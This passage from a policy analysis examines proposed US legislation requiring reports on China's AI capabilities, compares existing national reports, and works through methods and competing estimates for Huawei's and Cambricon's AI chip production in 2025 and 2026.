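No legislature outside the United States appears to require a regular report devoted to a rival's AI. Taiwan comes closest. Its National Defense Act requires the defence ministry to send the legislature a report on China's military power every year, though it does not specifically require the ministry to cover AI. The report comes with the proposed budget, so legislators can read about the threat while they are deciding what to spend on defence. An American report on China's AI would likewise be more useful if it arrived before Congress wrote the yearly defence bill.

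Japan's Ministry of Defense publishes a yearly white paper that discusses China's armed forces and their interest in AI. It is more useful on military plans than on chips or computing capacity. Dutch law requires the country's intelligence services to report publicly to parliament each year, and the services have used these reports to warn about Chinese attempts to obtain Dutch semiconductor technology. The Dutch government has good reason to watch this closely, since the chip-equipment maker ASML is Dutch. But the reports cover the services' own work and threats to the Netherlands, and do not try to measure what China can build.

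Britain has produced relevant work but does not require it every year. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published a long report on China in 2023, which covered technology among many other subjects. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, mainly to learn what they can do and how dangerous they are rather than which country is ahead. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has compared AI research and companies in Europe, China and the United States, mostly to show where Europe stood. That work is closer to an economic comparison than to an assessment of a rival.

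Chinese state bodies study American AI too. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, under the science ministry, has published an index of countries' AI innovation that ranks the United States first and China second. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has estimated how the world's computing power is divided between countries. American analysts could compare its estimates with their own if they first checked what each side counted as computing power. An estimate that includes ordinary servers and phones is a poor measure of the capacity to train large AI models. Any assessments by China's intelligence services are secret and may be quite different from the published ones.

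### The main reports compared

| Report | Frequency | AI indicators | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War, on China's military | Yearly | Stockpiles of chips and memory; dies obtained from TSMC; state chip funding; military uses | No estimate of AI chip output or total compute in its AI passages; size of model gap not given; evidence mostly from 2024 |
| ODNI, on worldwide threats | Yearly | China's rank as a competitor; use of AI in combat | Rank does not show how close China is; AI disinformation skipped in 2026 |
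| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, on trade and security | Yearly, with special topics that change | Weak points in the chip supply chain; remote access; military demand for Nvidia chips | "Substantial" compute gap is hard to compare between years; no fixed set of measurements |
| Taiwan's defence ministry, on China's military power | Yearly, with the budget | None required by law | AI coverage left to the ministry |
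| Japan's defence white paper | Yearly | Chinese military plans for AI | Little on chips or computing capacity |

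## Writing the request: the China AI Power Report Act and its alternatives

The existing official reports can say as much or as little about AI each year as their writers choose. The China AI Power Report Act would take away much of that freedom. The House bill requires every report to contain sixteen components, which break down into more than 120 items. About half of the items concern chips and the factories, machines and software behind them. The Senate bill keeps almost the same list but changes who writes the report, who receives it and what its writers can keep secret.

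### The sixteen components

The first five components cover how China designs and makes chips. For designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, the Commerce Department would report each AI chip's speed, memory, energy efficiency, size and likely cost, and how well it runs models trained on another company's hardware. A fast Chinese chip is of limited use to developers if moving their programs to it from Nvidia's CUDA takes months. Commerce would also count the chips produced in the past year and forecast production for the next.

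The components on factories would supply the numbers behind that count. For plants that make logic chips, Commerce would give the monthly capacity at each process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, usually labelled in nanometres), the share of capacity that goes to AI chips, and the yield at each plant. With an estimate of how many chips fit on a wafer, a reader could check whether the production figure was plausible. Commerce would also report capacity and yield for memory plants, along with the most advanced high-bandwidth memory they can make. An assessment of logic chips alone could badly overestimate China's output if its factories had plenty of processors but too little memory to match.

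Commerce would also cover Chinese companies that make chipmaking machines, in fourteen categories from lithography to packaging, and those that write chip-design software. The most demanding item is the "country of origin and supplier company for each piece of semiconductor manufacturing equipment" in plants that make advanced logic chips or high-bandwidth memory. A large plant has hundreds of machines. Foreign toolmakers' sales records would identify many of them, but not Chinese or second-hand ones. A count by type and supplier would take far less work and show almost as well where China depends on foreign machines.

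The components on factories, equipment and design software all require trends over at least the previous five years. This is one of the better choices in the bill, because Congress would see from the first report how fast China was moving, instead of waiting for the second. It would also force Commerce to apply the same definitions to old and new figures.

The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Chinese AI models most relevant to American national security and report their size, training compute and benchmark results. Commerce would also assess whether each model has advanced skills in cyberattacks or biology, or can "substantially automate or accelerate artificial intelligence research", and compare it with the best American models.

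One item on models is close to impossible to report. Commerce would have to give "the total number of tokens inferenced globally using the model" and the model's share of all the tokens that AI models process worldwide. A developer can count the tokens on its own servers, but nobody counts those that people generate privately with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The share is even harder to report because it also requires a total for every other model. Commerce could give figures for the large online services and state that they exclude private use, but the bill makes no provision for partial answers.

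Two more components cover applications and humanoid robots, the latter with ten items on subjects such as price, production and whether a person controls the robot remotely. Drones and other autonomous weapons have no component of their own. Commerce would have to describe how the Chinese armed forces use each selected model and count the humanoid robots in military service, but the bill does not specifically require anything on AI in targeting or command. A legislator worried mainly about a war over Taiwan would probably still learn more from the Pentagon's report.

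Research, funding, regulation and standards each have a component. The funding component requires "the sum total of China's national, provincial, and municipal investment in artificial intelligence", along with the name of each recipient and the amount each received. The bill does not define an AI investment, so the total could depend heavily on choices such as whether Commerce counted all of China's national chip fund. The regulation component is more unusual because it covers Chinese efforts to prevent people from losing control of autonomous AI systems, as well as censorship and other limits on AI companies. Information about those efforts would help American officials if the two countries ever negotiated over AI safety.

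The bill covers computing capacity in three components. The first covers capacity in China, including the five organisations with the most, and the second covers remote access to chips elsewhere. The third covers American chips diverted to mainland China, and would require Commerce to estimate "the percent of China's total compute capacity enabled through these chip diversions". That percentage depends on two uncertain numbers, the capacity of the diverted chips and China's total capacity. If Commerce overestimated the total, it would understate the share from smuggling even if it had counted every smuggled chip correctly.

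The bill does not require a total for the compute that Chinese companies can use. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the chips count as remote access, but they are neither in China nor diverted to it. Chips that Commerce licensed for sale to China count towards the country's capacity but not as diversion. Commerce could solve this without a change to the bill by including a short table that shows how much compute comes from Chinese chips, licensed imports, smuggled chips and rented chips.

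The last component is an assessment of how well US export controls work, which Commerce could not do properly without most of the others. The bill also sets priorities, starting with the chips, machines and parts that matter most for advanced AI, which gives a short-staffed department a good reason to spend more time on memory factories than on humanoid robots. But the priorities also include almost anything that could enable more advanced models, "including those not yet deployed or publicly disclosed", and Commerce would still have to complete all sixteen components.

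Some of the wording needs another edit. Both versions require a forecast for the "year proceeding submission", which presumably means the year after it. Neither specifies a calendar year, so the forecast in a June report could cover January to December or June to June. Both also suggest that Commerce explain a factory's yield by stating "how many are in current industry-leading datacenters", which measures use rather than how many chips on a wafer work. These mistakes are easy to fix before a bill passes. Afterwards, agencies may interpret the wording differently, or Commerce may change its interpretation from year to year.

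### Who writes the report, and when

The House bill makes Commerce alone responsible for the report. Commerce has the licence files, and Congress would know whom to blame if the report was late or careless. Commerce would have to consult the other agencies but could ignore their advice. If the Defense Department believed that Huawei was making twice as many chips as Commerce estimated, Congress might never find out. US intelligence agencies record dissenting views in their formal estimates, and Congress could require Commerce to include the other agencies' dissents in its report.

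Under the Senate bill, Commerce and State would write the report together. Involving State makes sense because it would have to help persuade allied governments to tighten their own controls. However, the two departments would have to agree on the text, which takes time and can encourage vague compromises.

Both versions include "relevant media outlets" among the outside experts whom the authors may consult. Including journalists is sensible because they can find relevant evidence, as Reuters did when it tracked down Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips.

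The first report would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and three more would follow, one a year. An end date makes the requirement easier to pass and gives Congress a time to ask whether anyone is using the reports. But four reports may be too few if the first is largely an experiment. In six months Commerce would have to settle definitions with other agencies, collect the data, write the report and clear it for release. If it chose poor definitions in a hurry, it would later have to either keep using them or change them and make the new reports hard to compare with earlier ones.

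The first report could also arrive too late for the Senate Armed Services Committee to use in writing its version of the yearly defence bill. If the requirement became law in late December 2026, the report would be due in late June 2027, and the committee finished its last defence bill on 16 June. Members could still use the report in floor amendments and negotiations between the chambers, but a fixed due date in March or April would be better.

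Both versions require American and allied figures beside the Chinese ones "where applicable". This helps because a million Chinese chips would mean something different if American companies had sold two million than if they had sold twenty million. But Commerce would have to decide what counts as American production, since Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Counting by factory location would make America look weak, and counting by designer would make it look dominant. Publishing both counts would be best, because the designer's nationality affects who controls sales and the factory's location affects what would happen if China blockaded Taiwan.

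### What Congress and the public would see

The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Commerce would have to put three things in the unclassified part:

- the number of AI chips that China's leading producers made in the past year
- a production forecast for the next year, including which foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) would make them
- the extent to which other countries, including the United States, use Chinese chips, models, chipmaking equipment and humanoid robots

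A short list like this keeps the most disputed numbers public while letting Commerce withhold sensitive details. But it omits China's total compute, the number of smuggled chips and the gap between Chinese and American models. Commerce could put all of these in the annex, and the public debate about them would change little.

A chip count can also fall while total computing power rises. Suppose Huawei made a million chips with one logic die each, then switched to a design with two dies and made 600,000. The published count would fall by 40%, even though Huawei would be using 20% more dies and probably producing more compute. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring Commerce to publish the chips' total processing performance as well as their number.

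The House bill, unlike the Senate one, has no exception for secret sources. If the best estimate came from an intercepted message, Commerce would have to risk exposing the source or publish a different number based on open evidence. In the second case, members with access to the annex might debate with a better number than their colleagues have. A compromise would let Commerce publish a rounded figure or a range, and explain anything it left out to the committees in the annex.

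Neither version requires Commerce to explain its methods or say how confident it is in its findings. This is a serious omission because the report would consist largely of estimates. The same evidence could support "between 600,000 and 1.4 million chips" or "about one million chips", but a legislator who saw the range would know not to rely too heavily on the number. Commerce also wouldn't have to compare each forecast with what happened. Adding that requirement would take one sentence in the bill, and the comparisons would show Congress whether the forecasts were accurate.

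The Senate bill would send the report to seven committees instead of two. It keeps both of the House bill's recipients and adds the two Intelligence committees, the Senate committees on Foreign Relations and on Commerce, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither version includes the Armed Services committees. The Senate's 90-day briefing must have both a classified and an unclassified part. It would let members ask about methods and confidence, which the report's text need not cover.

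The Senate's clause against duplication should save time, but the authors would need to check what they borrowed from other agencies. For example, copying the Pentagon's figure for Huawei's logic dies into a table of finished chips for 2026 would make the table misleading.

Some small wording changes in the Senate bill could also matter. The House bill covers "leading" chip designers, factories and equipment makers, while the Senate bill drops "leading" for all three groups. Read literally, the Senate bill would require the report to assess every Chinese company in these fields, however minor. On the other hand, it covers any successors to Huawei and Cambricon, so a reorganisation would not take their chips out of the report. It also refers to the five most capable "PRC entities", where the House bill refers to entities "in China". That might allow the report to include data centres that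 Chinese companies own abroad, although the component as a whole is still about capacity inside the country.

### Shorter requests

Other members of Congress have proposed shorter lists. H.R. 5287, the China Advanced Technology Monitoring Act, would require a Pentagon report on Chinese chipmaking. According to CongressDocket, the report would have nine elements, including China's industrial policies, its chip partnerships with other countries, and the effects of Chinese dominance in chips on the American economy. The Pentagon would also assess how well American and allied export controls work, while the China AI Power Report Act covers only American controls. Allied controls matter because a US ban on a chipmaking machine achieves little if China can buy a similar one from Japan.

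H.R. 5287 also has stronger rules on publication. The Pentagon would have to post the unclassified part, or a summary of it, on a government website and announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The China AI Power Report Act does not require this. But H.R. 5287 is much less specific about numbers. It requires a year-by-year assessment of China's progress in making AI chips, which the Pentagon could probably satisfy with several pages of description and no production figure.

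LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB6275* lists another related bill, H.R. 6909, the China AI Threat Assessment Act. Its title suggests that it focuses more on the dangers of Chinese AI than on measuring the whole industry. It is unclear what the bill would require.

The House Appropriations Committee, which drafts the government's spending bills, made a different request in 2026. Its draft funding bill for the State Department would require the department to report on China's AI within 180 days, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*. In the report, which appears to be a one-off, the department would name China's "specific AI leaders" and compare how the United States and China approach AI safety, ethics and security risks.

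Its most interesting requirement is that the State Department report China's progress towards AI that can do research autonomously and improve its own performance "without human intervention", and compare this with American progress over the same period. The department would use "independent, publicly available benchmarks", which outsiders could rerun to check the results. But a developer may have trained its model on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. The systems closest to improving themselves may also be unreleased ones that companies use internally, so the department could not test them.

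"Without human intervention" is also a very demanding standard. An AI system could do 90% of a laboratory's research while a few people chose the projects, and it would still not meet it. A report that only recorded whether any system had reached full autonomy would miss most of what Congress needs to know. The China AI Power Report Act has more useful wording because it covers models that substantially speed up AI research even if people remain involved. It also leaves Commerce free to use private tests that developers have not seen.

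The same draft would support work on ways to verify possible international agreements on advanced AI. Verification would need somewhat different information from a report on who is ahead. To check a limit on training compute, for example, officials would need to know whether a particular data centre was breaking it, and a national compute total would be little help.

Appropriators can fund the work they request. The Star reports that the fiscal year 2026 law funding the Commerce Department gave $10 million to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The institute was to evaluate China's most advanced models and estimate how far they trail American ones. Neither version of the China AI Power Report Act provides money, although both would require a similar comparison and much other work.

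### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Author | Schedule | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act | Commerce | 180 days after enactment, then yearly for three years | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |
| S. 5382, Senate version | Commerce and State | Same as H.R. 6275 | Senate sent it to the Foreign Relations Committee in August 2026 |
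| H.R. 5287, China Advanced Technology Monitoring Act | Defense | By 1 May 2026, then yearly for five years | Progress unclear; first deadline has passed |
| H.R. 6909, China AI Threat Assessment Act | Unclear | Unclear | Progress unclear |
| House appropriators' request | State | Once, 180 days after enactment | Draft funding bill in 2026 |

The House bill has the most support on record, with a unanimous committee vote. PolicySoup's *S. 5382 (119th)* shows no action on the Senate bill after its referral to committee, and the American Institute of Physics listing *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* shows that the bill has one co-sponsor.

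The best chance for either version was probably the fiscal year 2027 NDAA. In June 2026, Moylan filed his amendment to add the House text, but this only submitted it to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor.

We could not establish whether the negotiated NDAA text of 8 December requires the China AI report or anything like it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe three measures on chip exports and tracking but do not mention a report on China's AI. This omission is weak evidence that the bill lacks one, because the bill has more than 4,000 pages and a short news story would probably leave out a reporting requirement. The House text does include a "Department of Defense semiconductor requirements study" in its research section, but the title suggests a study of the department's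 own needs.

It helps to search the full text for "artificial intelligence power" as well as the act's name, because Moylan's amendment omits the name and uses the heading "Report on artificial intelligence power of China". The requirement could also be in the parts of the bill on the State Department, intelligence or "Other Matters". The accompanying explanatory statement may be useful too, since negotiators often list dropped provisions there.

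If the NDAA does not include the reporting requirement, its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. The House could vote on the NDAA as early as the week of 8 December, but both chambers have little time to pass a separate reporting bill.

The appropriators' request will probably have to wait as well. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposed stopgap funding law, would extend temporary funding until 19 March 2027. It includes full-year funding bills for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the State Department. The new Congress would therefore have to write the State Department bill, and its appropriators could keep, change or drop the request for a report on China's AI.

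## Estimating how many AI chips the rival makes

Both versions of the China AI Power Report Act would require a public count of the AI chips that China's leading producers made in the past year. Most chip companies do not disclose exact sales, according to the methods for the research group Epoch AI's sales database, so the Commerce Department would have to estimate the number from evidence about factories and parts. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips or fewer, which was Commerce's own figure, to about 800,000.

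### From wafers to finished chips

Many mistakes come from mixing up dies and finished chips, so it helps to keep "chip" for the finished product. The calculation then has six steps:

1. Estimate how many wafers a month the factories give to AI chips.
2. Multiply by the number of dies that fit on a wafer.
3. Multiply by the yield, the share of those dies that work.
4. Divide by the number of dies in each finished chip.
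5. Estimate how many chips the supply of high-bandwidth memory would allow, and how many the packaging plants could assemble.
6. Take the lowest of the three results.

Engineers have a standard approximation for the second step:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, since wafers are round and dies are rectangular.

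Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on one of Huawei's AI systems, also describes two identical dies in each package, along with eight stacks of memory. The formula gives 106 minus 26, or about 80 dies, for a standard 300 mm wafer.

Suppose a factory used 1,000 wafers a month to make these dies, which would let it start 80,000 dies a month. At a 30% yield, 24,000 of them would work, enough for 12,000 chips a month or 144,000 a year. At a 50% yield, the factory would make enough for 240,000 chips a year. An analyst who watched only the building, the machines and the number of wafers would miss the difference, because all three would be the same in both cases.

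Yield also depends on die size. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield drops exponentially as dies get larger. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and about 143 such dies fit on a wafer. A factory with a 30% yield on the larger die could expect about 48% on the smaller one if the density of defects stayed the same. The same 1,000 wafers a month would then make about 415,000 chips a year instead of 144,000. An analyst who still used last year's assumptions would undercount output by nearly two-thirds.

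A limited memory supply can lower these estimates. The 240,000 chips in the example would need 1.92 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could get only 1.2 million stacks, it could assemble at most 150,000 chips, and a better yield on the logic dies would leave more unused dies in storage.

Packaging plants also ruin some of the parts they assemble. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, which would reduce those 150,000 chips to 120,000. The U.S. Senate bill covers packaging technology and equipment, but not how many AI chips the packaging plants can finish or what share of those chips work. Commerce would need both numbers to do the calculation properly.

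The last complication is that chips take months to make. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC, China's leading foundry, takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar products at TSMC (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). Wafers that SMIC starts in June therefore count towards the next year's output.

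A forecast of capacity "in 2026" may refer to capacity in December rather than the monthly average for the year. Epoch AI reads forecasts of Chinese memory capacity this way and also assumes a five-month delay between wafer and finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory by three-quarters.

### What evidence goes into each number

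To estimate wafer production, analysts usually start with equipment purchases. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and that SMIC could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. But equipment only sets an upper limit on AI chip production, because SMIC also makes phone processors with the same technology. SMIC's filings give its total capacity but not the share used for AI chips. Satellite images can show that a new factory exists and roughly when construction finished, but not which dies it makes or how many work.

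Suppliers' accounts can help analysts estimate packaging capacity. Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for joining dies, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that Chinese packaging plants were expanding, although some of the machines were probably for products other than AI chips.

Teardowns are the best evidence of what a chip contains. In a teardown, an engineer opens the package, measures the dies and looks for signs of who made them. In October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had made the critical components of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited this finding in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce. But a teardown of a few chips cannot show how many Huawei made, or whether it used the same suppliers all year.

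Analysts can estimate the rival's supply of memory from foreign suppliers' sales. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung shipped about 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of new US controls in December 2024 and the date they took full effect. With other suppliers included, China had about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

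Smuggled memory is much harder to count. Epoch AI treats two Samsung distributors' monthly revenue above their normal sales as revenue from smuggled memory, then converts it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If the true price was $30, the smugglers moved half as much memory. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, and Commerce should publish an estimate like this only as a wide range.

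Yield is probably the hardest number to get because factories keep it secret. *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?*, an online article, puts Huawei's yield at 40% in early 2025, up from 20%, with a target of 60%. The rise from 20% to 40% would double output from the same wafers, but the article is a weak source for a number this important. Even an accurate percentage can mislead, because chipmakers can often switch off the broken parts of a die and sell the rest, and companies may differ on whether they count such a die as working.

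Intelligence agencies could fill some of these gaps with a factory's internal yield reports or order book, but they can also miss a great deal. In *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, Huizenga says the US government learned that Huawei had obtained dies from TSMC only because a technology blog discovered it and told the Bureau of Industry and Security.

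Readers can use the production formula to check other people's claims. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, that is only 1.6 million dies, even if every one works. At a 30% yield, it is about 480,000 working dies a month, or nearly 6 million a year, so they probably meant "per year". Congressional staff could check Commerce's figures in the same way only if the report included the inputs as well as the final count.

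### Why a count of chips is not enough

US export rules compare fast and slow chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If a chip can work at several levels of precision, the rules use the highest result.

Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives it a score of about 15,800. The Ascend 950 scores 8,000 whether the calculation uses its roughly 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second or its 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations. Multiplying by the number of bits therefore prevents a company from making a chip look twice as powerful by quoting its speed on less precise numbers. Nvidia's newer B300 scores 54,000, almost seven times as much as the Ascend 950.

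Analysts often convert these scores into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips would provide only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. A legislator who saw only the chip counts would overestimate Huawei's processing power relative to Nvidia's by a factor of more than six.

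Total processing performance has its own weakness, because it ignores memory. The Ascend 950PR, one version of the 950, holds as much data as the 910C but can move it only half as fast. This matters when a large model generates an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly. The choice of measure can also change the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates imply that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its 2026 output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in processing power but 1.4% in memory bandwidth.

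Software problems can keep a chip well below its rated performance. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C should deliver nearly 80% of an H100's performance. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who put the figure at 60%. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

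Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. The House Select Committee on China acknowledges that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system outperforms a leading Nvidia system on one benchmark, but the Huawei system uses 384 chips and the Nvidia system uses 72, less than a fifth as many. Comparing the two systems would make Huawei look ahead, even though its chips are weaker and it cannot build many such systems.

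Commerce should therefore publish memory bandwidth as well as the number of chips and their total processing performance. Software is harder to quantify, but Commerce could run the same few models on Chinese and American chips and report the speeds. The Senate bill already calls for such tests.

### Commerce's estimate for 2025

The best-known official estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a House hearing on 12 June 2025. His superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had already mentioned a figure of 200,000 chips. Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether this was the government's formal estimate, and whether it covered only Huawei or all Chinese AI chips.

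Kessler replied that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a news report on the hearing. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. He warned Congress not to take comfort in the number, because China was investing heavily and "catching up quickly".

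The wording soon changed as others repeated the estimate. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000", which turned an upper limit into a single figure. By December, McGuire was writing that Commerce had said China would make 200,000 AI chips, which applied an estimate for Huawei alone to all Chinese producers, including Cambricon.

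Independent estimates were mostly higher. McGuire lists a range of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. He also considers a scenario with 800,000 chips, which he calls double the highest public estimate. But three months earlier, Patel and colleagues had estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

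McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues give a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, for the number of 910Cs that Chinese memory could support in 2026. McGuire may have attached their forecast to the wrong year.

Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 chips in 2025. This supports the SemiAnalysis estimate, but less strongly than an independent estimate would, because Epoch AI uses some of the same data on memory. If SemiAnalysis was wrong about the stockpile, both estimates could be wrong.

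The gap with Commerce's estimate most likely comes from the dies Huawei got from TSMC. Patel and colleagues put these at more than 2.9 million. At two dies per chip, that is enough for nearly 1.5 million 910Cs, which matches the figure Huizenga later gave. Kessler spoke of "production capacity", so Commerce may have counted only what Chinese factories could make from start to finish. In that case, Huawei could have made 200,000 chips with Chinese dies and another 600,000 with Taiwanese ones, and both estimates would be roughly right. However, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was already making Ascend dies in large numbers. If they were right, Commerce's estimate was too low even for chips with Chinese dies.

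The TechInsights teardown makes Commerce's figure look more reasonable, because it shows that Huawei was still relying on foreign parts. Huizenga went further, saying that public reporting left it unclear whether Huawei had made any AI chips without the TSMC stockpile. Too few chips have been opened to settle that question. A yearly report could at least give the number of counted chips that contained foreign dies or foreign memory, which would also show how many Huawei could make once its stockpiles ran out.

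Commerce has not publicly explained how it reached its estimate of 200,000 chips. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, a year after the hearing, Kessler (2026) asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to more than double his enforcement budget, to $301 million. His written statement, whose title mentioned the "AI Arms Race," did not update or correct the estimate of Huawei's output. A reporting mandate would be useful even if the first report was no more accurate, because Congress could require Commerce to revise its old figures whenever better evidence appeared.

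### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 is the most detailed one available. It starts from memory, which Epoch AI believes limits Huawei's output more than logic dies do.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from China's CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
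| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The first row shows why an earlier forecast now looks too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign high-bandwidth memory. They considered slower types of memory but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR to use slower memory and handle the part of the work that least needs fast memory, which is reading a user's prompt before the model starts to answer. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate would be 750,000 chips, well within the earlier forecast. Patel and colleagues were right about the shortage but underestimated Huawei's ability to work around it.

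The first row is also less certain than it looks, because the 750,000 comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Half of Epoch AI's total therefore depends on Huawei meeting its target. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a total of 1.5 million Ascend chips, but this too is what Huawei expected to ship, not a count. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. This is consistent with a shortage of parts, but strong demand could also explain it.

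Huawei's production target for 2026 measures something different from Epoch AI's figure, although the two seem to agree. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies that year, enough for at most 800,000 chips at two dies per chip. That total includes dies Huawei already had in storage, so it isn't a measure of one year's production. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that the plan included about 600,000 finished 910C chips.

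The highest estimate may have had the most influence. The House Select Committee on China cites a Bloomberg report that when the administration decided to allow H200 sales, it considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Two million would need 16 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is more than China's entire stockpile of 13 million, and Huawei had used much of that by the end of 2025. The estimate could be right for the number of dies SMIC was able to produce, but not for finished chips. McGuire's most aggressive scenario, also 2 million chips, has the same problem, though it is less severe because half of the chips are Ascend 950s.

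Some analysts estimate processing power directly instead of counting chips. Feith, testifying to the Senate in June 2026, cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. The institute expected 6.89 million from the United States. Huawei's range equals about 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s in total processing performance. This is lower than Epoch AI's estimate, but the two groups agree that Huawei's output is a few per cent of America's.

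#### SMIC's wafers

Analysts disagree more about whether SMIC has enough capacity. Patel and colleagues forecast that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, a figure they called conservative. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 2.1 million working dies. Even at a poor yield of 20%, SMIC could make those dies with about 6,200 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of its forecast capacity. On these numbers, memory supply would limit Huawei's production long before wafer capacity did.

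But in November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give priority to Huawei, as the House Select Committee on China notes. The rationing suggests that capacity is scarce. SMIC may have less capacity for advanced chips than Patel and colleagues think, its yields may be worse, or makers of phone processors may want most of the wafers. McGuire points out that the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C, which could mean that SMIC has trouble making powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve the yield, which is consistent with McGuire's explanation. Commerce could do a lot to settle the question by finding out how many wafers SMIC gives to each major customer.

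#### Cambricon and CXMT

Cambricon, Huawei's best-known Chinese competitor, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. This target can't simply be added to Huawei's 1.5 million, because the two companies compete for the same wafers and memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory. The remaining 25% would supply only about 70,000 chips with as much memory as Huawei's 950DT, and Cambricon would have to share it with companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. To reach its target, Cambricon would need a large stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, smuggled supplies, or chips that use slower memory.

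In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for at least 250,000 910C chips. Epoch AI expects CXMT and the smaller XMC to supply enough for 240,000 950DT chips. A 910C needs eight stacks and a 950DT needs four, so Epoch AI's forecast requires only about 960,000 stacks for a similar number of chips, not counting stacks lost in packaging. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI assigns a quarter of CXMT's output to other companies.

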